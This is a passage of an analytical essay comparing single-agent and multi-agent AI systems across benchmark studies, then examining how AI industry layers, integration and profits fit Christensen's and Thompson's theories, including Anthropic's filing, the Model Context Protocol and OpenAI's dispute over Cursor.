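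### Speech and driving

Google's work on voice search comes close to testing Shah's prediction that end-to-end systems overtake composed ones as data and computing power grow. Its older speech recognizers were chains in which an acoustic model identified the sounds, a pronunciation dictionary turned them into words, and a language model chose the likeliest sentence. In *Listen, Attend and Spell* (2015), Chan and colleagues trained a single network on about 2,000 hours of voice searches. It got 14.1% of words wrong, or 10.3% when combined with a separate language model, while the chain got 8.0% wrong. Two years later, in *State-of-the-Art Speech Recognition with Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Chiu and colleagues trained a single network on 12,500 hours of recordings. It got 5.6% of words wrong, compared with 6.7% for the chain. Engineers had also improved the network's design by then, so the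 extra data may not explain the whole change.

Until 2024, ChatGPT's voice mode used three models in sequence, one to transcribe the user's speech, one to write a reply and one to read it aloud. OpenAI gave the average delay as 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. The second model received only text, which left out the user's tone of voice. OpenAI then trained a single model, GPT-4o, end to end on text, images and sound, and reported an average delay of 0.32 seconds. These are the company's own figures, and part of the improvement may come from a faster model.

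Developers still use chains, however. OpenAI's 2025 guide for developers offered both designs and described the chain as the more predictable one. A company that takes orders by phone may care more about a transcript it can check than about a reply two seconds sooner. If many such companies choose chains because both designs are good enough, that would fit Christensen's theory, but we would need sales figures to know.

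The evidence from driving is harder to interpret. In 2023, Dauner and colleagues won the nuPlan challenge, a competition for driving software, with a planner that relied mostly on hand-written rules. The simulator gave each planner the positions of other road users, so the competition tested only the planning stage of driving. Tesla replaced much of its hand-written driving code with an end-to-end network in 2024. In December 2025, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described a mixed design. Its parts have different jobs, but they exchange lists of numbers and Waymo can train them together. The system also produces a readable description of the road and the objects on it, which helps Waymo check the driving.

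McCluskey's test looks for independently trained modules, so Waymo's joint training counts against Drexler, although the parts of Waymo's system still have separate jobs. Tesla's and Waymo's safety records can't be used to judge which way of training is better, because the two companies also use different sensors and maps.

### What a handoff costs

A developer can compare one agent with several without new training by giving copies of the same model different instructions. Whether several agents do better depends on how well each does its part and how often they misunderstand each other.

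Suppose an insurer divides a claim into five parts: reading the claim, checking the policy, estimating the damage, calculating the payment and writing to the customer. Five services each do their part correctly 96% of the time. Each of the four handoffs between them passes on everything that matters 97% of the time. A single agent has no handoffs but does each part correctly only 94% of the time. If all these errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chances of handling the whole claim correctly are:

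| System | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five services, handoffs at 97% | 0.96⁵ × 0.97⁴ | 72% |
| One agent | 0.94⁵ | 73% |
| Five services, handoffs at 99% | 0.96⁵ × 0.99⁴ | 78% |

The services are better at every part of the job, but they still do slightly worse overall than the single agent if their handoffs are only 97% reliable. The two designs perform equally well when handoffs are about 97.4% reliable. Better interface standards could therefore determine which design performs better, even if the services don't improve.

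If the single agent improves to 96% on each part, it handles 82% of claims correctly and beats the five services unless their handoffs are perfect. This matters when the services are copies of the same model as the single agent, because a copy can do its part better than the agent only if it benefits from something like narrower instructions or more time to think.

Handoffs also give developers a convenient place to check the work. If a checker catches half of each service's errors and the service then tries again, each service succeeds about 98% of the time. The five services then handle 80% of claims correctly, even if each handoff succeeds only 97% of the time. A single agent can check its own work too, but a completed form may be easier to check than a long chain of reasoning.

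### A shrinking advantage

Early experiments with groups of agents found large benefits. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, took results that earlier papers had reported for ChatGPT and ran similar comparisons with a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming tasks, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems:

| Test | ChatGPT: one agent, then several | Gemini: one agent, then several |
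|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 67.0%, 87.7% | 90.2%, 93.2% |
| MBPP | 52.2%, 68.2% | 79.6%, 80.8% |
| GSM8K | 77%, 85% | 93.8%, 94.6% |

The gains had to shrink somewhat, because an agent that already gets 94% right has few errors left to fix. But the groups also fixed a smaller share of the single agent's errors. That share fell from 63% to 31% on HumanEval, from 33% to 6% on MBPP, and from 35% to 13% on GSM8K.

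Part of the decline may come from how the experiments were done. Gao and colleagues couldn't reproduce the benefit originally reported for one programming system, so they rewrote its prompts and dropped one of its three agents. The earlier figures may have been too high, or the changed system may have been worse. The gain on GSM8K is too small to rely on, since in another of their comparisons the group of agents scored 93.6% and the single agent 94.0%.

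The groups cost much more to run. Models read and write text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and developers usually pay by the token. Across nine sets of tasks, the groups wrote 2 to 22 times as many tokens as the single agent. They read up to 220 times as many, because each agent has to read what the others have written.

Difficult mathematics was the main exception. On AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students, a single agent solved 25.0% of the problems and a group of agents that debated their answers solved 38.3%. These percentages fit 15 and 23 correct answers out of 60, so the test was probably small. The group used 20 times as many tokens.

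To find out why groups didn't help more, Gao and colleagues compared individual answers. In about 80% of cases, the single agent and the group were both right or both wrong, which suggests that the hardest part of a task usually decides the outcome however the work is divided. Sometimes the group made things worse. In one mathematics problem, an agent found the right answer, but another agent left it out of a summary, so the agents in the next round never saw it. In a programming task, a reviewer listed so many unusual cases that the programmer failed a task it could otherwise have done.

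A developer can use far fewer tokens by trying a single agent first and calling the group only if the answer fails a check. On HumanEval, this method solved 94.5% of the tasks with about a third of the tokens the group used. It works only where answers are easy to check, such as code that programmers can test.

### The same amount of thinking

A group of agents that uses 20 times as many tokens as a single agent may do better simply because it does more reasoning. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, therefore gave single agents and groups the same limit on thinking tokens, not counting the question and the final answer. They used four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each question required finding several facts in succession, such as a film's director, then her birthplace,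 then the river that runs through it.

They tested five kinds of group. In the one most like a single agent, a planner divided the question into steps, agents worked through them in order, and a final agent wrote the answer. In another, two agents answered separately and criticized each other before a further agent decided. The average scores were:

| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Agents in sequence | Debate |
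|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela give little weight to the results at 100 tokens, because neither design has room to reason usefully with so few. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent had the highest average score, though debate nearly matched it at 5,000. Debate scored higher in some cases. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, it scored 47.0% on the harder set of questions, against 41.9% for the single agent.

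Tran and Kiela also give a mathematical reason to expect a single agent to win. Let *C* be everything the first agent can see, *M* the message it sends to the second, and *Y* the correct answer. The agent writes *M* using only *C*, so a result called the data processing inequality applies:

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

Here *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The inequality holds because anyone who has *C* could write *M* and then do whatever the second agent would do with it. So the best possible use of *C* can't produce more errors than the best possible use of *M*.

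Real models don't make the best possible use of their input, especially when it is long or confusing. To test how much this matters, Tran and Kiela damaged the text given to Qwen3-30B. The single agent still did better than the agents in sequence when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the sequence was clearly better when they replaced 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics narrowed the single agent's lead but didn't reverse it.

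The inequality also assumes that the second agent learns only what the first one tells it. This was true in these experiments, which used only text and no tools. The assumption fails if one agent reads a company's accounts while another searches the news, because together they may see more than a single agent could read.

### Six kinds of work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested agents that use tools. The researchers, from Google and MIT, ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Besides a single agent, they tried agents that worked separately and had their answers joined together, agents under a lead agent, agents that debated, and a mixture of the last two arrangements. The table gives average scores and the relative change from one agent to a group:

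| Kind of work | One agent | Best group | Change, best group | Change, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
| Tasks at a computer's command line | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
| Making objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

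Averaged over all the tasks and arrangements, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied widely. In financial analysis, one agent could study official filings while others examined news and operations, and a lead agent could combine their findings. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the ingredients and made the object. A group assigned one agent to check which ingredients were available, although every agent could already see them.

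A design structure matrix would show that the parts of the financial analysis hardly depend on each other until the end, whereas each step in Minecraft depends on the one before. Checking also mattered, as groups whose agents worked separately, with nobody comparing their answers, averaged 37.0% across the six kinds of work, while single agents averaged 46.6%.

Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The office tasks are an exception, since a single agent succeeded 63% of the time and the best group of agents still did slightly better. The statistical support is also weak, because the effect behind the exact threshold is no longer significant once the analysis allows for similarity among results from the same kind of work. The study covers only six kinds of work, so it is hard to separate the effect of a high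 single-agent success rate from the effect of steps that depend on each other. Its strongest models date from 2025, and a threshold that fits them may not fit current ones.

Another source of doubt is that the paper doesn't make clear whether every system had the same token budget. It says that each had the same total number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial. But it also reports "overhead" of 58% to 515% for the groups, which it describes in one place as a larger token budget. These percentages match the increase in turns, from 7.2 for a single agent to 44.3 for the most complicated group, so the budgets may have been equal, with the groups taking many short turns.

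Adding more agents also eventually stops helping. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens each in groups of about eight. But a group that uses few tokens per agent can still produce worse software than one agent would.

### PublicAgent

Some researchers think even strong models need a division of labour. In *PublicAgent*, Montazeri, Feng and Sha (2025) built a system that answers questions such as how common high blood pressure is among American adults. One agent clarifies the question, another finds a public dataset, a third analyses it and a fourth writes a report, while a coordinating agent directs them. The researchers tested five models on 50 questions, removing one of the four agents at a time and leaving the coordinator to fill the gap. Another AI model then judged which version produced the better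 report.

With GPT OSS 120B, the highest-scoring model in this system, the complete version won 97.5% of the comparisons on average. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it won only about 70% on average, where 50% would mean no difference. Those results ranged from 53% to 84%, depending on which agent was missing and what the judge was assessing. Montazeri and colleagues concluded that specialization helps however strong the model is, but the benefit differed greatly between these two models.

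The experiment also doesn't compare a group with one well-equipped agent. Taking the springs off Ulrich's trailer would show that a trailer needs springs, not that the springs have to be a separate part. Similarly, the system did badly without its analysis agent, but a single agent might have done the analysis just as well. Only the analysis agent needed the tool that runs code, so removing it may have removed the tool too. The researchers also didn't give the two versions equal budgets.

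### Anthropic and Cognition

In June 2025, two companies that build agents published advice that seemed contradictory. Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent running on Claude Opus 4 delegates work to several others running on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. On the company's own test, this system did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone, presumably a relative gain, such as a rise from 40% to 76%. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The multi-agent system found the answers by dividing up the work, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

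Anthropic attributed the benefit mainly to using enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. daniel-guooo's *Multi-Agent Systems Are Really About Designing Parallel Work* reports Anthropic's estimate that an ordinary agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a group of agents about 15 times as many, so a group uses nearly four times as many as one agent. This experiment therefore doesn't contradict Tran and Kiela, who held thinking tokens equal. It suggests that a group can be a practical way to use more tokens on a task than one agent could use well.

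In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, imagined two agents dividing the work of copying the game Flappy Bird. One makes a background in the style of Super Mario, and the other makes a bird that doesn't match it. Neither agent can see the other's decisions, and a third has to combine their results. Yan recommended using a single agent that keeps the full history of its work, with a separate model to shorten the history when it gets too long. His recommendation is an engineer's judgement, and he gave no measurements to support it.

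The two companies disagree less than the title suggests. Anthropic's main example was research, where agents can read different sources without interfering with each other, and it warned that groups of agents are poorly suited to tasks with many dependencies. Cognition was writing about software, where one decision affects many others. Kim and colleagues' results for financial analysis and Minecraft show the same difference.

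In *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, Martinez and Franch (2026) examined 80 publicly ranked approaches to fixing real software faults, from single models without agents to complicated groups of agents, and found that no architecture was consistently best. Most of the top entries used proprietary models, especially Claude 4 Sonnet. The choice of model may therefore have mattered more than the number of agents, though entrants also chose their own budgets and tools.

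### One model in two harnesses

A harness can change a score a lot even when the model and the number of agents stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes it, tested OpenAI's newest model in two harnesses and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* in September 2026. The model scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. It scored 99.9% in a harness that let it use OpenAI's features for managing its context. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare models.

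Managing context means deciding what a model can still see of its earlier work. In a long game, a model that forgets what it learned in the first few moves has to learn it again. The 37-point gap shows that this kind of software can take a model from failing over a third of the test to passing nearly all of it. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far, since the model scored 62.7% without OpenAI's features. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue more reasonably that a score belongs to the whole configured system, including the model, the harness and the environment it works in.

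But the gap doesn't show that a company has to design its model and harness together. The two scores come from one model, and OpenAI's features might help other models just as much. Suppose another company's model scores 30% in the Standard harness:

| | Standard harness | With OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Other model, if the features help any model | 30% | 70% |
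| Other model, if the features suit only Astra | 30% | 30% |

If the other model improves to 70%, the features are a better module that any developer could copy. If it stays at 30%, the model and harness depend on each other, and Astra's advantage comes from integration in Christensen's sense. Astra's two scores are consistent with both possibilities. We also can't tell from them whether one agent is better than several, or how well either harness would work in an office.

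### Which results fit which theory

Shah's prediction fits speech recognition best, since the chain led when data was scarce and the end-to-end network later overtook it. Gao and colleagues found that the single agent caught up as models improved, which supports the narrower claim that a better model gains less from dividing its work among copies of itself. Their results also seem to fit Shah's prediction, but the experiments can't have tested his claim about training, because nobody trained a whole group end to end.

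These comparisons of one agent with several fit Christensen's theory poorly. The theory holds that a performance shortfall favours integration, but groups helped most in financial analysis, where a single agent succeeded about a third of the time, and on AIME, where it solved a quarter of the problems. The theory also assumes that modular products are cheaper or easier to vary, whereas a group of agents usually costs several times as much as one. Once a single agent is good enough, its users have no reason to pay for a group. The ARC-AGI-3 gap would fit Christensen's claim that standard interfaces sacrifice performance, but only if OpenAI's features suit its own model especially well.

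Neither theory explains why the same groups did so well at financial analysis and so badly in Minecraft. Knowing how much the parts of each task depend on each other helps more to explain the difference.

Nearly all of these experiments used copies of one general model with different instructions, not specialized services like those Drexler described. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixtures of models on web research. Under a lead agent, mixed groups scored 12.6 points lower on average than groups made up only of the stronger model, while mixed groups that debated scored 2.0 points higher. But all the models were general, so mixing them isn't the same as using specialized ones.

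Cognition has since built something closer to Drexler's idea. In October 2025 it released SWE-grep, a model trained to find the relevant parts of a large program and pass them to the agent that writes the code. Cognition said SWE-grep searched about as well as the leading general models in a tenth of the time. This doesn't conflict with Yan's advice, because an agent that only searches makes few decisions that constrain another agent. But SWE-grep is only one service attached to a general agent. A full test of Drexler's proposal would compare a team of such specialists with one agent on the same budget, then replace one specialist with another company's and see whether the team still worked.

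## Integration and profit in the AI industry, from 2023

Experiments can show whether one agent or several do a task better, but Christensen's theory also predicts which companies will make money. To check this for AI, we need to know the industry's layers. Chip makers sell processors to cloud companies, which run data centres and rent out computing power (compute). Laboratories use compute to train models and run them for customers. A harness turns a model into an agent, and an application, such as an office suite, gives the agent work to do.

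### Who owns which layer

In 2024 Ben Thompson compared how four large technology companies combined these layers. Writing in Stratechery, he called Google the Apple of AI because it trained its Gemini models on its own chips, ran them in its own data centres and built them into its own products. Amazon was at the other extreme. It treated models as largely interchangeable and offered many companies' models through its Bedrock service. Microsoft had its own cloud and applications but relied on OpenAI's models and mostly on Nvidia's chips. Meta built models for its own apps and had no cloud service to sell.

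By late 2026 such companies were harder to classify, because many of them bought from their rivals and sold to them:

| Company | Main layers it owns | Dealings with rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Chips, cloud, models, applications | Sells compute to Anthropic, resells its Claude models, leases compute from SpaceX |
| Amazon | Chips, cloud | Sells compute to Anthropic, resells Claude |
| Microsoft | Cloud, applications | Sells compute to Anthropic, resells Claude |
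| SpaceX | Data centres, models, harness | Leases compute to Anthropic and Google |
| Anthropic | Models, harness | Rents compute from all four companies above |
| OpenAI | Models, harness, applications | Supplies models to Microsoft and SpaceX |

The entries for Anthropic's suppliers come mainly from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). SpaceX is on the list because it merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026. It also rents compute to the open-model developer Reflection for $150 million a month, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026).

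A company can own several layers without designing them as one product. Google makes both chips and models, but Anthropic runs Claude on Google's chips and on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic couldn't do this if Claude depended tightly on one maker's chip, although its engineers have to adapt their software to each. Joint design may still help. Thompson inferred that Google's infrastructure and model teams had almost certainly worked together to let Gemini 1.5 take in two million tokens at once.

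### Thompson changes his mind

In 2024 Thompson doubted that Google's approach would win. He expected models to become commodities that developers would treat like processors, so the companies that reached the most customers within one layer would benefit most. He changed his mind in Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (March 2026). He argued that an agent needs a model and a harness that work closely together, and that the companies that integrate them should earn the profit.

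Thompson's first piece of evidence was Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released to little fanfare in November 2025. In December, the same model suddenly seemed able to do much more in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Thompson credited changes to the harness. His second was that Microsoft, which had wanted its customers to be able to switch models freely, launched an office agent, Copilot Cowork, that depends on Anthropic's technology. Microsoft sells the agent in a package costing $99 per user per month, twice as much as its previous top package.

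The story of Opus 4.5 has the same weakness as the ARC-AGI-3 scores, because the better harness might have helped other models just as much. Microsoft's decision is better evidence because the company gave up something it wanted. Still, Anthropic's product may simply have been ready first.

Another Microsoft product, GitHub Copilot, suggests the opposite. GitHub added the Grok 4.6 model to this coding tool two days after SpaceX released it, according to the newsletter The Signal. Even if GitHub had early access, it probably didn't redesign its harness around Grok. benn (2026) also argues in *Your agent will be your undoing* that agents aren't very hard to build. If so, companies that sell only a harness will struggle to keep their profits.

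### What the Model Context Protocol standardizes

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data, and other large laboratories adopted it the following year. The owner of a tool runs a server that lists what the tool can do and what information each request must contain. The harness includes this list in the model's input. When the model outputs a request to use the tool, the harness sends the request to the server and returns the result to the model.

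Without a standard, developers would need 5 × 40 = 200 connections to make each of five harnesses work with each of forty tools. With a standard protocol, they would need only 5 + 40 = 45 implementations, one for each harness and tool. Developers can then replace a tool without rewriting the harness.

However, the standard covers only the form of a request and a result. Suppose a company replaces a search tool that returns three short passages with one that returns fifty long ones. Both follow the protocol, but the new tool may fill the model's context with irrelevant text. By the Christensen Institute's conditions, this interface isn't fully modular, because it leaves a dependency that the developers may not have predicted. MCP also doesn't standardize how a harness manages a model's context or checks its work, which is the kind of integration Thompson thinks agents need.

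An open protocol doesn't give tool makers much power either. Hydari and Muzaffar point out in *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) that the protocol doesn't determine which tool an agent selects, how the agent ranks the alternatives, or when the agent's owner substitutes its own tool. A small travel company could connect its booking tool to a popular assistant and get no bookings, because the assistant always picks its owner's tool.

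### Good enough for whom?

AI may have overshot what some customers need while still falling short for others. Thompson thinks several models are already more than good enough for most of what people ask chatbots about, such as cooking or basic medical questions. He also thinks most people don't want to pay for AI. This is consistent with overshoot, but people also refuse to pay for products that aren't useful enough.

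Apple's strategy fits the theory better. The theory predicts modular designs for customers who don't need the best model, and Apple uses one for Siri, licensing Gemini from Google and building its own harness. Horace Dediu, whom Thompson quotes, puts the price at about $1 billion a year and says that Apple can change suppliers if a better model appears.

Companies that use AI for work have a wide choice of prices. The table uses list prices from July and August 2026, including one from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and applies them to a job in which the model reads a million tokens and writes 200,000:

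| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 | $6 | $2.20 |
| Grok 4.6 | $2 | $6 | $3.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 | $11.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 | $20.00 |

Grok 4.6 and Sol had the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, but Grok cost less than a third as much. Fable 5 scored higher than both and cost more than six times as much as Grok. If many companies keep paying that premium, Grok presumably isn't good enough for them.

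These prices are only a rough guide, because one model may use more tokens than another for the same job. They also don't show how much of each model customers buy. The best way to test for overshoot would be to follow one group of customers for several years and measure what share of their spending goes to cheaper models. Dediu cites a claim that 80% of startups seeking venture capital build on open models, but this figure counts startups rather than spending, and such startups aren't typical customers.

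Anthropic's sales suggest that many companies still want better AI than the cheapest models offer. Nearly 12,000 organizations spend at least $100,000 a year with the company, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier. Anthropic also says it lacks the compute to meet demand.

Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed, however. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) gives revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and, from media reports, $16.8 billion in the third. Quarterly growth therefore fell from 147% to 45%. The article discusses whether demand is nearing saturation, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. A shortage of compute or stronger competition could also explain the slowdown, so one quarter of slower growth isn't good evidence of overshoot.

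### Why better models can create more demand

In the crossing-time model, a product takes much longer to become good enough if users' needs grow almost as fast as its performance. Thompson gives a reason to expect this with AI. People who used the first chatbots had to check the answers themselves. A coding agent can write a program, run it, and try again if it fails, so people give it jobs that take hours. Each job may use the model many times, and one person can direct several agents. Demand for compute can therefore rise steeply even if few people use agents.

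Small gains in reliability can also make much longer jobs possible. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes. It will finish a 69-step job about half the time (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5). At 99.9% per step, it can do 693 steps with the same chance of success. A company satisfied with the older agent for short jobs may want the better one for jobs ten times as long.

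This won't happen with every task. A better model can't do much more for someone who wants a menu translated, and a company will pay for longer jobs only if they are worth more than they cost. So the same person might have a chatbot that is better than they need and an agent that isn't good enough.

### Where the profit is

Christensen's law of conservation of attractive profits predicts that profit will move from modular stages to neighbouring stages that aren't good enough yet. In AI, most of the profit so far seems to be in chips. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. Its net income was $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Quarterly results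 like these are normally unaudited.

The laboratories' finances were mostly private until Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) reports these figures from the filing:

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.5 billion |
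| 2024 | $0.4 billion | $3.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $8.1 billion | $42.0 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion | $80.7 billion |

US rules require audited annual accounts in such a filing, but half-year figures are normally unaudited. About $72 billion of the net loss for 2026 comes from a rise in the value of investors' notes and similar instruments, many of which they can exchange for shares. These became more valuable because Anthropic did, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss. The operating loss is therefore a better guide to the business than the net loss. Between April and June, Anthropic made its first operating profit, of almost $1 billion.

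OpenAI has filed its own accounts only confidentially, so outsiders can't make the same comparison for the two companies.

If models were commodities, competition should push their price down towards the cost of running them. Anthropic charges far more than that cost. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to run Claude for customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. After partner fees and marketing, it kept 66 cents.

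But Anthropic also has to train new models to keep its customers. In total, it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, or 55% of revenue, and much of this goes to cloud companies and the chip makers that supply them. It has also agreed to buy more compute, worth roughly $800 billion by Tom's Hardware's estimate. The five largest deals with stated amounts would cost about $103 billion a year, more than twice its annualized revenue for April to June. Its operating profit could therefore disappear if sales don't keep growing quickly.

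These results fit Thompson's later view of models better than his earlier one, since Anthropic sells both a model and a harness and earns a large margin on them. But Nvidia's profit in one quarter was nearly four times Anthropic's reported revenue for a similar period. Chips may not be good enough yet either, as a defender of Christensen could argue, but when several neighbouring stages aren't good enough, the law doesn't predict which will earn the most.

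The idea of a bottleneck explains Nvidia's profit at least as well as Christensen's theory does, because customers want more compute than they can get and few companies make the best chips. The two explanations lead to different predictions if chips become plentiful while customers still want faster ones. Nvidia's margins should then fall if scarcity was the cause, but stay high if Christensen is right and its chips remain the hardest part to improve.

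Memory chips could provide an earlier test. Nvidia has promised to spend $390 billion on supplies and capacity, and most of the latest increase is for memory. Several companies make similar memory chips, so if they earned large and lasting profits, that would suggest scarcity explains those profits better than integration does.

### Cursor and its supplier

A company that builds an application on another company's model can lose access to that model even if the interface works perfectly. Cursor, a coding tool, lets programmers choose between models from several laboratories. In June 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion to compete with Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX and Cursor had already been training a model together.

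SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August. On August 28, OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on November 12 and would give it no new models before then. OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel for a limited time after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would obey its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Ending the supply would also have hurt a competitor of OpenAI's Codex, and outsiders can't tell how much this influenced the decision.

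IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that OpenAI had turned access to its models into a competitive tool, which would push companies to integrate models and harnesses more tightly. IDC also noted that programmers could still use OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts. The technical connection was therefore modular and would have kept working, but Cursor was losing the right to include the models in its own service.

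OpenAI dropped its plan to cut off Cursor's access. It extended the access on November 12 and announced a new agreement on December 2. By then, SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build. The tool will offer the GPT-6 models under stricter rules on their use, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Neither company disclosed the price.

Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats some guesses by TechCrunch about why OpenAI and SpaceX reconciled. OpenAI may have wanted more revenue before going public, and SpaceX may have wanted to keep popular models in a product that had just cost it $60 billion. If so, each company depended on the other. SpaceX's willingness to make a deal also suggests that some programmers don't regard Grok as a full substitute for OpenAI's models, which would be unexpected if models were already commodities.

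### Who answers for the result

Some work might stay in one organization even if every model were good enough and every supplier reliable, because somebody has to take responsibility for it. Hydari and Muzaffar developed this argument in May 2026. An agent can replace the software a lawyer uses to start a search, but the lawyer is still responsible for the brief she files in court.

They expect a company to buy or sell an AI capability as a separate component if the result is easy to check and someone else can take responsibility for it. Reading invoices meets both conditions, because a clerk can compare the output with the original and a supplier can agree to pay for mistakes. If either condition fails, they expect one organization to keep control of the evidence, the review and the final approval. An auditor's opinion fails both, because another expert would have to repeat much of the work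 to check it and the auditor can't hand over professional responsibility to a software company.

Many companies should therefore do both. An accounting firm might sell its document reader as a tool that any agent can use, while keeping control of the audit. Hydari and Muzaffar call the records, review procedures and rights of approval "accountability assets", and count them among the complementary assets that, in Teece's account, often determine who profits. A general model may draft an audit report cheaply, but the client can't use the report without the evidence behind it and an auditor's signature.

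Dividing such work carelessly creates what they call "rule debt". Suppose a manager tells an agent to approve any invoice below $10,000. The company later lowers the limit to $5,000 in its official policy, but nobody remembers the manager's instruction, so the agent keeps approving invoices for $8,000. The company is responsible for these payments even though its accounting system never contained the manager's rule.

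This reason for integration doesn't depend on a performance shortfall, so integration could last after AI becomes good enough, though it needn't be permanent. Hydari and Muzaffar expect more work to become separable as checking gets cheaper and as insurers, certifiers and regulators make responsibility easier to transfer. They cite automated investment advice, which grew within existing rules for investment advisers after US regulators explained what they expected of it. A serious failure could have the opposite effect.

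The argument is plausible, but the paper illustrates it with cases and doesn't test it. The paper uses "integrated" to mean that one organization controls the evidence and approval. An accounting firm that switched to a different company's model every month would still count as integrated, although its software would be highly modular. The software supplier, its customer or a professional could keep control, so the theory doesn't predict which of them will earn the profit. Researchers could test the theory by comparing tasks that are equally easy to divide technically and checking whether companies outsource fewer of those for which they can't transfer responsibility.
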